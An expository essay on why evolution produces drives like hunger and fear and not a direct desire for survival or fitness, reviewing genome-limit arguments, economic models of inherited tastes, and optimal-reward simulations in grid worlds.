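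The small-sample argument holds only if food keeps its value over many generations while its location changes within a few. This seems likely for sugar and salt. The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that an inherited taste would beat learning from the number of offspring under these conditions. Biologists can only infer that hunger evolved because of this advantage, since they have no ancestral population with fitness-only rewards to compare.

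### What a genome can specify

An inborn desire to survive would avoid the sampling problem. An animal that wanted to live, and knew that food would keep it alive, would eat even if eating were not rewarding. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), against the view that an animal without a separate drive to eat would starve. The difficulty is giving the animal this desire and knowledge.

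In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that genes can't directly make people afraid of death. He thinks that people's concepts form mainly in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that its connections are probably random at first. As a child learns about the world, a concept of death forms there, but its exact location and the pattern of activity that represents it are unpredictable. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person. The genome therefore can't specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death. It can wire circuits to the nerve cells that leave the retina, because their location is predictable. Turner compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees but can't know in advance where in the trained network the concept of a tree will be.

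The genome's size also limits what it can specify. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, while an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That is more than 10,000 connections per bit, so the genome can't specify each connection individually. It could still specify a few important circuits in detail, so its size alone doesn't rule out a circuit for death.

Samuelson and Swinkels add that selection can change tastes much more easily than knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour whichever taste leads to more offspring, however complicated the chain of events in between. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. They estimate that a summary of what people know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages and would probably still guide people less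 well than their tastes do.

One objection to Turner is that concepts might form in predictable positions relative to one another, so an inherited circuit could locate the concept of a person at a fixed distance from the visual areas. Turner replies that people who are blind from birth still care about others, even though their functional areas develop so differently that the circuit would reach the wrong place. A commenter on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* answers that a difference in anatomy doesn't show that the concept is harder to locate, since nobody knows how the anatomy relates to the computation.

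Another reader suggests that the genome could identify death by its relation to other things. Death follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would work, because many of these are learned concepts too. He put the probability that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%. These are personal estimates, and no experiment has settled the question. His argument gives good reason to expect that an inborn desire to survive would be hard to evolve, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

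### From crude detectors to learned concepts

People clearly have strong feelings about things their genes could not specify. Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes accepts that people's concepts are learned and tries to explain how inherited reactions become attached to them. He divides the brain into a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and striatum, and a "steering subsystem", which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify the circuits of the steering subsystem, which has its own crude detectors. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, responds to some kinds of movement and to simple face-like patterns before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

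Suppose a small dark shape scuttles across the floor. A crude detector triggers a jolt of alarm just as the person recognizes a spider, which activates the learned concept in the cortex. Byrnes proposes that "short-term predictors", mainly in the striatum, learn which signals from the cortex predict the jolt. After some encounters, thinking of a spider produces a little alarm by itself, and the person hesitates before entering a shed where somebody has seen one. The genes have to specify the detector, the alarm and the predictor, but not where in the cortex the concept is.

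Such a predictor might attach alarm to everything a person is aware of. Byrnes first answered that a sudden threat captures attention, so the person is mostly thinking about the spider when the learning happens. A critic objected that somebody who sees a spider land on an exercise bike must also be paying attention to the bike, yet doesn't seem to become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes conceded that his first answer didn't cover this case. He now accepts that the person also learns some alarm about the bike, but thinks it would usually be too weak to notice and would fade after a few encounters with harmless bikes. If spiders jumped out of five different bikes over a few months, the person would start to feel nervous around bikes.

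Experiments on monkeys support this combination of inheritance and learning. In 1989, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka reported that laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys learned to fear toy snakes after watching videos of other monkeys reacting to them with fear. When the researchers edited the videos so that the monkeys seemed to fear flowers, the viewers did not learn to fear flowers. Something inherited makes snakes easier to fear, but the monkeys still had to learn the fear through experience. Newly hatched geese normally learn to follow their mother, but will follow a person if they see one instead at the right age, which is the kind of error a crude detector would produce.

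A computer model shows that a simple detector can also help with more abstract learning. As Asterisk describes it, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) proposed that infants have an inborn detector for one object making another move. The model uses this cue to learn what hands look like, then learns to tell where someone is looking, on the assumption that people tend to look at hands. Asterisk also reports that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory puts most of the detailed inherited instructions. But Asterisk acknowledges that Byrnes has not fully worked out his proposals for particular human instincts. The evidence shows that crude detectors can guide learning, but not that human feelings such as shame develop as Byrnes describes.

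An animal cannot learn to fear death by experiencing it, because it is not alive afterward to learn. It can learn to fear things that precede death, such as falling, choking or a predator's approach. A person who later finds out that all of these can kill may come to fear death itself, because it is the danger they have in common. A desire to survive could therefore develop from several inherited alarm responses, even if no gene specifies that desire.

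### Drives came before the concept

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins describes how genes could prepare an animal for conditions that aren't predictable in detail. The animal could have a built-in list of rewards, such as a sweet taste, orgasm, a mild temperature and a smiling child, and a list of punishments, such as pain, nausea, an empty stomach and a screaming child. It would repeat whatever led to a reward and stop whatever led to a punishment. This would require far fewer detailed genetic rules, and the animal could cope with changes its ancestors never met. The lists don't include survival or the number of one's offspring, though a smiling child comes fairly close.

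*Thou Art Godshatter* adds a historical reason. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An early mammal could not work out that eating sugary food in autumn would give it the fat to survive winter and breed in spring, but it would eat the food anyway if it tasted sweet. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get things that already felt good. In Yudkowsky's view, this needed only a small change to the brain, whereas replacing all the drives with a single desire for fitness would have meant rebuilding the system. Selection can't do that in one step, because it works by gradual changes and each version of the animal has to survive and reproduce.

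Human ancestors also could not have desired fitness, because they had no concept of it. Biologists have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, and the modern idea of fitness is newer and harder to grasp. For example, a person counts as half related to a sister but almost unrelated to a chimpanzee, even though people share about 95% of their genes with chimpanzees. This is because relatedness depends on the genetic variation that two relatives share within their species. An animal that pursued fitness without knowing this would help the wrong individuals.

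Drives almost certainly came before any idea of survival. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 nerve cells and is very unlikely to have such an idea, yet it backs away from harmful heat. Yudkowsky's explanation of why the drives remained is harder to test. It also works better for fitness than for survival, since burials suggest that people have understood something about death for tens of thousands of years. Selection could have added a desire to survive without removing hunger or pain, so the fact that drives came first does not explain why it wouldn't have. The extra desire may have been of little use, because a person who feels hunger and pain, loves their family and can plan ahead already has plenty of reasons to avoid dying.

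### Suffocation, fear of death and fitness

The alarm people feel when they can't breathe looks very much like an inborn drive to survive. In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues studied a woman known as S.M., who had lost both amygdalae, the deep brain structures that researchers most often associate with fear. She had shown no fear of snakes, spiders or a haunted house, but she panicked when she inhaled gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, as did two other patients with similar damage. The alarm therefore doesn't depend on the amygdalae.

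But the alarm responds mainly to a build-up of carbon dioxide, while the immediate danger in suffocation is usually a lack of oxygen. Someone breathing pure nitrogen gets no oxygen but still exhales carbon dioxide, so they may lose consciousness with little or no feeling of suffocation. The alarm is a proxy, like hunger, and it works because the two problems nearly always occurred together in the past.

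Fear of death is directly about survival, so it is a stronger candidate for an inborn desire. In a 1984 review of research on children's understanding of death, Mark Speece and Sandor Brent concluded that most children come to understand between the ages of five and seven that death is permanent and happens to everyone. By then they have had years of experience with pain and fear. One commenter on Turner's essay argues that if aversion to death were inborn, children would dislike death as soon as they learned what it was, but that they often have to learn from others that it is bad and isn't just a long sleep. The reader who proposed identifying death by its relation to other things concedes that fear of death could come from other fears, but still thinks genes could encode a fear of death.

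The age at which children begin to fear death can't alone show whether the fear is inborn, because an inborn fear that depended on the concept of death would also appear only after the child had learned that concept. Whether the fear appears as soon as the child learns the concept, or only once the child has worked out what death would take away, would be more informative. Until somebody shows that it appears immediately, the simpler explanation is that people fear death because it would end everything else they want.

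Some biologists adopt the null hypothesis that people behave as if their ultimate goal were to maximize fitness. The hypothesis concerns the evolutionary reason for behaviour, so people can still pursue food, comfort and company for their own sake. Its supporters expect selection to work through feelings, by making food and friendship pleasant and pain and ostracism unpleasant. The hypothesis implies that these feelings should usually lead people to act in ways that serve their fitness, which can be tested against behaviour such as using contraception.

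## Why an animal with imperfect knowledge should want food for its own sake

An animal that understood the world perfectly, in the sense that it always drew the right conclusions from its evidence, would not need hunger. It would eat whenever eating led, on average, to more descendants, and not otherwise. Samuelson and Swinkels show that such an animal does best if it wants only descendants, because any extra liking for food would sometimes make it eat when the risk was too great. It could not see the future, so it would still sometimes meet a leopard at the waterhole, but different desires would not have helped it.

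Several economists argue that real animals enjoy food for its own sake because they draw wrong conclusions. A taste for food can make up for a mistaken belief. This argument differs from Robson's point that animals have too few offspring to learn from, because it applies even to an animal that makes one choice and never learns from it.

The economists treat evolution as a designer who picks the animal's utility function, a rule for how much it wants each act and each outcome. The animal then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. The designer is a metaphor for selection among inherited tastes.

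### Eating or leaving the food

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an animal finds food and either eats it or leaves it. The animal succeeds if it lives long enough to reproduce, and its chance of success is p if it eats and q if it doesn't. Both chances vary from one occasion to the next. A rival guarding the food lowers p, for example, and a drought lowers q by making it dangerous to skip a meal.

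The animal can't see p and q directly. It gets a noisy signal of each, s_p and s_q, and turns each signal into an estimate by a fixed rule, φ. It gets a utility of 1 from success, 0 from failure, and y from the act of eating, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore eats when

y + φ(s_p) > φ(s_q).

If y is 0, the animal eats only because it thinks eating will help it survive and reproduce. If y is positive, it also enjoys the food. The animal wants to survive in either case, so comparing the two cases tests whether an inborn desire to survive would make a liking for food unnecessary.

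The argument depends on the restriction that the animal applies the same rule φ to both signals. A statistician would use a different rule for each, trusting a reliable signal more than an unreliable one. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that an animal isn't born knowing how reliable its signals are. If it were born knowing this, it could estimate both chances correctly, and a desire for success would be enough.

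Write Δ for the true advantage of eating, p − q, and δ for the animal's estimate of it, φ(s_p) − φ(s_q). Proposition 1 says that the best y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

The left side is the average true advantage of eating when the animal's estimate of that advantage is exactly −y. The animal can't decide in these cases, because its enjoyment of the food just cancels the harm it expects. If eating were better on average in these cases, a slightly larger y would make the animal eat, and it would succeed more often. If eating were worse, a slightly smaller y would help. At the best y, neither change would help. The argument assumes that the true advantage tends to rise with the estimate, so the animal's beliefs can't be systematically backwards.

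So y = 0 is best only if eating the food and leaving it are, on average, equally good in the cases where the animal thinks they are.

### A worked example

Suppose an animal's chance of success if it eats is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and its signal about that chance is exact. Its chance of success if it leaves the food is always 1/3, but its signal about that chance is a random number between 0 and 1. The animal treats both signals as the true chances.

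A fully informed animal would ignore the random number and eat whenever p was above 1/3. It would leave the food a third of the time, with a 1/3 chance of success, and eat the rest of the time, with an average chance of 2/3. Its overall success rate would be (1/3)(1/3) + (2/3)(2/3) = 5/9, or about 0.556.

The animal that wants only success eats when p is greater than the random number, which happens with probability p. Its rate of success is

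∫₀¹ [p · p + (1 − p) · 1/3] dp = 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.500.

An animal that also enjoys eating, with y between 0 and 1, eats with probability p + y, or always if that sum is above 1. The same integral then comes to

1/2 + y(1 − y)²/6,

which is largest at y = 1/3.

| Animal | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Wants only success (y = 0) | 0.500 |
| Mild liking for food (y = 1/6) | 0.519 |
| Best liking for food (y = 1/3) | 0.525 |
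| Always eats (y = 1) | 0.500 |
| Fully informed, wants only success | 0.556 |

The best taste for food recovers a little under half of what the animal loses through ignorance. Without the taste, the animal wrongly refuses food on 4 occasions in 18 and wrongly eats on 1 in 18. With it, wrong refusals fall to 1 in 18 and wrong meals rise to 3 in 18. No other value of y would serve the animal better, although its appetite might look faulty to an observer because it eats on half of the occasions when it should leave the food.

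The animal in Samuelson and Swinkels' example lives in exactly the conditions that shaped its tastes, yet the best liking for food it can have is still one that often misleads it. Their explanation of unhelpful cravings therefore doesn't require conditions to change, unlike the common explanation that people evolved where food was scarce and now live where it is plentiful.

### Close cases and average errors

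The best y is 1/3, twice the animal's average error. The random number averages 1/2, while the true chance from leaving the food is 1/3, so the animal underrates eating by 1/6 on average. With a liking of 1/6, the animal is undecided when the random number exceeds p by 1/6. The random number can't exceed 1, so p lies between 0 and 5/6 in these cases and averages 5/12. That is better than 1/3, so the animal should eat more. With a liking of 1/3, p lies between 0 and 2/3 when the animal is undecided and averages 1/3, so eating and leaving the food are equally good on average.

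A small change in a taste can alter a choice only when the options are almost equally attractive, so only those cases matter. An animal about to starve will eat whether or not it likes the food slightly more.

An animal can need a push towards eating even if it overestimates the advantage of eating on average. Suppose the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ when the animal's estimate is δ, and its estimates average 0.4. The true advantage then averages only 0.3. But when the estimate is −0.2, the true advantage averages 0, so the best y is 0.2. The animal overestimates the advantage when food looks good, but this doesn't affect its choices because it should eat then anyway. It underestimates the advantage when food looks bad, so without the push it refuses food when its estimate is between −0.2 and 0, although eating would be better on average.

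The push should be stronger when the estimate is more weakly linked to the truth. If the true advantage were 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can hold their eyes open for a few seconds, but the urge to blink soon becomes overwhelming, presumably because they rarely have good evidence that they should stop blinking.

Being right on average isn't enough either. In another example, eating and leaving the food each succeed a quarter of the time, and the animal's estimates of both are correct on average. But its signal about leaving the food never goes above 1/2, so it is never undecided about the best meals. When it is undecided, eating succeeds only about 18% of the time, against 25% for leaving the food, so the animal does best with a mild dislike of eating.

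An inborn taste for an act therefore makes up for what an animal doesn't understand about it, so the animal needs no taste for acts it does understand. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't also need an inborn liking for courtship. Moths probably can't work out that other moths gather at a light, so they seem to have an inborn liking for flying towards it. This helps to explain why people want food and sex for their own sake, but not each step towards getting them. The benefits of food and sex come late and are hard to trace, but people can generally work out for themselves how to get them.

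### What ancestors' experience adds

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) divide the relevant facts into long-standing ones, such as the value of fatty food, and local ones, such as where the prey is today. The best choice depends on both. Robson and Robalino's foraging model divides the facts in much the same way.

Four cases are possible, depending on whether the individual knows the long-standing facts and whether its tastes can change with every local fact.

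| | Tastes respond to every local fact | Tastes ignore local facts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual knows the long-standing facts | Case 1: wanting offspring alone works, and so does an automaton | Case 2: wanting offspring alone works |
| Individual doesn't know them | Case 3: an automaton works | Case 4: wanting offspring and the act itself works |

Rayo and Robson reject the top row because it requires knowledge people aren't born with. For example, children tend to be healthier if their parents' immune systems are compatible, but hardly anybody choosing a partner knows this or could check it. Compatible partners seem to smell good, however, so a preference for their smell takes the place of that knowledge.

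In case 3, the animal gets a utility of 1 for the best act in its exact circumstances and 0 for anything else. It would need to inherit an immense list of circumstances and the best act for each, and would have no reason to think about consequences. Rayo and Robson consider this unrealistic because people constantly draw inferences and change their plans. They concede that their explanation of why humans did not evolve this way is speculative.

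That leaves case 4, though real tastes fall somewhere between it and case 3. For example, a hot drink is more pleasant to someone who is cold. Rayo and Robson ignore such effects to keep the model simple.

By their Theorem 1, an individual in case 4 whose utility equals offspring plus a term for the act makes the choice it would make if it had both kinds of information. The theorem's main condition is that stronger evidence of either kind always calls for more of the act.

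Suppose an animal has to decide how much food to store for the winter. Storing an amount x when the ideal is σ reduces its fitness by (x − σ)². Its ancestors' experience suggests an ideal of s = 10, while the weather and other local evidence suggest t = 4. The best estimate of σ is a weighted average, λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the ancestral evidence's share of the total precision. If the ancestral evidence is three times as precise as the local evidence, λ is 3/4 and the animal should store 8.5.

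An animal that wanted only offspring would store 4, because it knows only t. Rayo and Robson's formula gives it the utility

U = −(x − σ)² − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)².

The fraction in front of the second term is 3. The animal expects σ to be 4, so it chooses x to minimize (x − 4)² + 3(x − 10)², which gives x = 8.5. If the weather had pointed to 14 instead, the same utility would have led it to store 11, which is again the right answer. The animal feels uneasy when its store is much smaller or larger than 10, but it never learns that its ancestors' experience pointed to that number.

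The added term looks much like the drive in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, which in the simplest case is also a squared distance from a set point. It also explains how an animal can appear to sacrifice offspring for food. The animal that stores 8.5 appears to give up fitness, because its own evidence suggests that 4 would be best. But that evidence is incomplete, and the animal leaves more offspring by storing 8.5.

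The strength of a taste therefore depends on how good the ancestral evidence is compared with the individual's. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers there are more dangerous in total than polar bears because hikers meet many more of them, yet hikers worry more about the bears. Hikers rarely have a good reason to walk up to a large carnivore, so an inborn fear is enough to guide them. They have many good reasons to cross rivers, however, and must judge each crossing on the spot.

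This result is more favourable to inherited tastes than Samuelson and Swinkels's, where the best taste recovered less than half of the loss. Rayo and Robson's individual interprets its local evidence correctly and lacks only the ancestral evidence, and its taste can vary with how much it does. Samuelson and Swinkels's animal misreads its evidence and has only one number, y, to correct every mistake. Real animals probably both lack ancestral evidence and misread the evidence they have, so the perfect result is best treated as an upper limit. Rayo and Robson revised their paper in 2014, but IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists it only as a working paper.

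### Why a taste and not a belief?

Both models work only if selection can change tastes more easily than beliefs. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an animal born overestimating its chance of success from eating by 1/3 would make the same choices as one that valued eating itself at 1/3. The model excludes the first animal by assuming a single rule φ, because overestimating p but not q would take two rules.

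The assumption is reasonable, as the case of carrots and vitamin A suggested, but it is a matter of degree. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that people seem to be born with some knowledge of grammar, which would fill a couple of dozen pages. Their argument allows for such inborn knowledge, since it requires only that selection can't fit an animal's beliefs to every situation it will meet.

A taste also has the advantage that evidence changes it less easily than a belief. An animal born believing that famine was likely might reasonably stop believing it after many years of plenty, and then starve in the next famine, whereas a liking for fat would have lasted through those years. People still enjoy a sweetener when they know it contains no calories, which suggests that the liking doesn't rest on a belief about calories.

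Samuelson and Swinkels think an animal should revise its beliefs slowly about famine but quickly about where the herds have gone, because migration routes change within a few years. They think the basic difficulty is that selection can't give an animal the knowledge of how fast to learn about each thing.

Neither model accurately describes an animal that has no idea of offspring or survival, since both assume that it wants these things and tries to predict them. But the models do cover the extreme case where an animal's estimates are worthless, and there the best taste is strong enough to make the decision by itself. This case fits a worm that backs away from heat, and perhaps most animals when they deal with consequences more than a few days away.

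In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) accept that tastes make up for the difference between an animal's predictions and the truth. But they object to another claim they find in these papers, that how much animals like an act is unrelated to how much it benefits them. Animals presumably had feelings before they could predict anything, and at that stage they would have died out if they hadn't liked what benefited them. Korb and Brumley argue that prediction evolved later and had no opportunity to break this link.

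They tested this in a simulation on a grid of 41 by 41 cells, where agents inherited both a liking for one of two acts and beliefs about how likely each act was to lead to reproduction. In one set of runs, the agents at first underestimated how likely the act they could inherit a liking for was to lead to reproduction. Their average liking for it reached 0.84 when likings evolved from the start and beliefs from step 150, but only 0.40 when beliefs evolved first.

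The simulation is a weak test of the theory because each act's chance of success stayed fixed throughout a run. Samuelson and Swinkels call this case trivial, since selection can just reward the better act. Any liking strong enough to produce the right choice then works equally well. Agents whose beliefs were accurate from the start and never changed did not need a liking, yet their average liking still reached 0.74.

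Samuelson and Swinkels say that acts with a large average benefit will tend to be strongly liked, and that powerful urges to eat or to flee from dangerous animals are no surprise. The objection is therefore also partly aimed at a claim they don't make. It applies better to Rayo and Robson, since the abstract of their 2014 revision says that an individual's ignorance of an outcome's significance determines how much it wants that outcome. Korb and Brumley's point about the order of evolution is plausible and fits both models. An animal that can't predict anything is as ignorant as possible, so its tastes have to reflect the whole benefit of each act.

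### When the animal learns more

Better information can make an animal with fixed tastes worse off. Suppose the animal in the worked example learns that leaving the food always gives it a 1/3 chance of success. If it wanted only success, its success rate would rise from 0.525 to 0.556. But it still values food for its own sake at 1/3, so it eats whenever p + 1/3 is greater than 1/3, which is practically always, and its success rate falls to 0.500.

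The same thing happens in the winter store. If the animal learns what its ancestors' experience showed, its own best estimate becomes 8.5, but its old taste still pulls it towards 10. So it stores about 9.6, counting the ancestral evidence twice. A person who eats more both because a doctor recommends it and because the food tastes good may make a similar mistake.

If the improvement in knowledge lasted for many generations, selection would weaken the taste. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, an animal that knows nothing about the benefits of eating should have a y of at least 1, so that it always eats. The best y falls to 2/3 as the animal's information about eating becomes perfect. It stays above 0 because the animal still has no useful information about what happens if it leaves the food.

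People can adjust faster than this if they treat their feelings as evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that someone who feels uneasy about a business deal should take the feeling seriously, because judging whom to trust mattered throughout human evolution. But they think people should discount an urge to put on 20 pounds before winter, since the risk of starvation has changed. To do this well, a person needs to know roughly why the feeling evolved, and they assume in their model that animals never reason this way.

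### Can the models be tested?

Samuelson and Swinkels try to explain why food is harder to resist when it is in front of us. A person deciding whether to hunt for a steak may have good evidence about the dangers of the trip, but a person deciding whether to eat a steak on the table has little evidence about whether eating is wise. In one numerical example, the two choices have the same average chance of success, but the best push towards accepting is 3/8 for the steak on the table, where the person's information is poor, and 1/8 for the hunt, where it is better. Steak tastes the same either way, so a liking for steak can't produce both pushes by itself. Selection can solve the problem by combining a liking of 1/8 with a penalty of 1/4 for passing up food in plain sight.

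A penalty for seeing food would explain why people put the cashews away before dinner, even when they are sure they could resist them. The usual explanation is instead that people give too much weight to the present. If the penalty comes from seeing the food, hiding it should help, but locking it in a glass box should not help much. Someone who only worries about giving in later should be satisfied with the glass box. An experiment could compare hiding the food with locking it in a glass box, though this would test whether the penalty exists, not why it evolved.

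The model also gives a reason why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. Suppose each crossing of a swamp with poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and the other 999 crossings are uneventful. Somebody who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe and crosses it daily has about a 31% chance of dying within a year. Now suppose a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest sick. Eating it once is twice as deadly as crossing the swamp once, but the survivors discover their mistake at once and stop, so the total risk is 0.2%. Inborn fears should therefore be strongest for dangers that give no warning before they kill. Researchers could test this by checking whether the dangers people commonly fear are the ones that give no warning.

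Rayo and Robson apply their model to the monkeys that learned from videos to fear snakes but not flowers. A watched animal's behaviour already reflects the ancestral evidence, so it is more worth copying where that evidence is precise. In their simplest case, the observer should give the other animal's choice a weight of 2/3 when the ancestral and individual evidence are equally precise, and 10/11 when the ancestral evidence is nine times as precise. But the weight never falls below 1/2, however poor the ancestral evidence is. The model therefore correctly predicts that monkeys learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers, but it doesn't explain why they learned no fear of flowers at all.

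Their 2014 revision also applies the model to the fall in birth rates as countries grew richer. People who want many things besides children may well spend extra income on those things. But demographers already knew about the fall and have other explanations for it, including lower child mortality and longer schooling, so the fall is only weak evidence for the theory.

The larger difficulty is that the models can fit many different results. An animal with better information usually does best with a weaker taste, but Samuelson and Swinkels also construct a case in which the animal should have no taste where its information is poor and a definite dislike where its information is better. *Recent Developments in Evolution* warns that economists can too easily explain a behaviour by building it into their model, though it expresses hope that evolutionary foundations will impose some discipline.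 Vromen complains in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's earlier evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other research on evolution.

A stronger test would measure an animal's ignorance separately from its tastes. Researchers could compare two nutrients that a species needs equally, one whose lack causes illness within hours and another whose lack shows only after months. The animal can learn about the first from experience but not about the second. If the economists are right, young animals that have never eaten either should usually have a stronger taste for the second.

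## Simulations that search for the best reward function

Researchers can give one group of software agents rewards resembling ordinary drives and another a reward only for the equivalent of offspring, which nobody can do with animals. They can also control what each agent can perceive and how long it lives. If hunger and thirst make up for an animal's limitations, then a limited agent should do better with similar rewards, and the benefit should disappear when those limitations are removed.

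### The optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the question as a search. They fix the agent's way of learning and a measure of fitness, then compare reward functions. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one under which the agent's learning yields the highest expected fitness over a range of environments:

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

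Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from the reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into and the chance events during its life. The agent learns only from r and never receives F.

The search has one loop inside another:

1. Choose a reward function.
2. Pick an environment at random and put a new agent in it.
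3. Let the agent learn from the reward for a whole lifetime.
4. Score the agent's fitness.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in other environments, average the scores, and go on to the next reward function.

The outer loop corresponds to natural selection and the inner loop to learning. Anything that is the same in every environment can influence the reward function, while each agent has to learn whatever differs. Singh and colleagues (2010) point out that the fitness-only reward is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward function can't do worse than that, but only experiments can show whether it does better.

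### Thirst in a grid world

The 2009 experiment takes place on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and their positions vary between environments but not within an agent's lifetime. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops hunger for one step. Drinking stops thirst for longer, and thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each later step. A thirsty agent can't eat. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking doesn't directly increase it.

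The agent therefore has to keep going back and forth between the food and the water. They are at least five moves apart, so an agent that walks straight from the water to the food has at most a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving before it gets thirsty again.

The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best reward function was:

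| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step while it is thirsty. A drink keeps thirst away for ten steps on average, so it saves the agent about 0.4, starting while it is still at the water. With a fitness-only reward, drinking gains no value until the agent has happened to drink, reach the food in time and eat, and then that value has to spread back along the whole route. In the bottom row, a fed agent oddly gets more reward if it is thirsty, but fed steps are so infrequent that Singh and colleagues leave them out when they calculate the penalty for thirst.

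Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only reward penalized thirst. The penalty worked best at 0.04 and gave an advantage only in a narrow range around that value. Some reward functions made avoiding thirst so rewarding that agents were thirsty much less of the time but didn't eat enough. This is reward hacking, and the search rejected those functions because it scored fitness separately from reward.

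The search for the best fitness-only reward allowed negative values for hunger. A simpler fitness-only reward, which gave 0 for hunger, did very badly, probably because it gave the agent little reason to explore. The agent starts with value estimates close to 0. If it receives −0.01 for each hungry step and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that stays hungry can expect a discounted total of −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. Each action it tries then turns out worse than it estimated, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. If it receives 0 for hunger, no action turns out worse than estimated. The paper plots the advantage of the best reward overall over both fitness-only versions without stating its size, but reports that the differences are significant (p < 10⁻⁵).

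### Boxes and hidden worms

Another experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains prey, which the agent can eat only in the step after it opens the box, before the prey escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes.

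In one condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The best reward function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for being fed. A hungry agent got −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half-open, which gave it a reason to open even empty boxes. Agents spent the first half of their lives learning where the boxes were and how to open them, so they already knew this when food appeared. Agents with a fitness-only reward could only start learning at that point. Singh and colleagues compare the early behaviour to play.

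When food was available from the start, the best reward function gave a reward of 0.7 for being fed with both boxes open and 0.3 with only one open. This made the agent run between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, which is longer than the trip to the other box, so running gets more food than waiting. Agents with a fitness-only reward mostly stayed at one box and waited.

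The largest difference came from a smaller grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see the worm only when they are on the same square. The agent builds a model of the world and plans far ahead, but the model uses only what the agent observes now, so it leaves out which corridors the agent has just checked.

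The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a novelty bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. The table shows the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
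| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The fitness-only agent usually got stuck because its model kept predicting food in places where it had found food before. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The best reward gave almost seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating, which made the agent search the corridors systematically. The agent still needed some reward for eating, because otherwise it would have had little reason to eat the worms it found.

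### Limits on planning and perception

An agent can eat more worms when its reward is mostly for something else. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) explains this by the agent's limitations. If an agent had no limitations, no other reward could improve on one based only on fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels found the same for an animal that understands the world perfectly.

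To test this, Sorg and colleagues let the agent see the worm from anywhere and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The agent sometimes needed to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. When it couldn't plan ahead at all, it acted randomly whatever its reward. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, the fitness-only reward worked as well as any other. At depths in between, the novelty bonus helped, because an agent that can't foresee a meal needs some other reason to go somewhere new. In some cases the bonus helped at least as much as planning two steps further.

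They also tested limits on what the agent could perceive or model. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps. The last column is for an agent without the limitation, except in the last two rows, where it is for an agent that always avoids the places it can't model.

| Limitation | Fitness-only reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see worms from a distance | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
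| Can't tell two dark squares apart | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Misunderstands the wind from a fan | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

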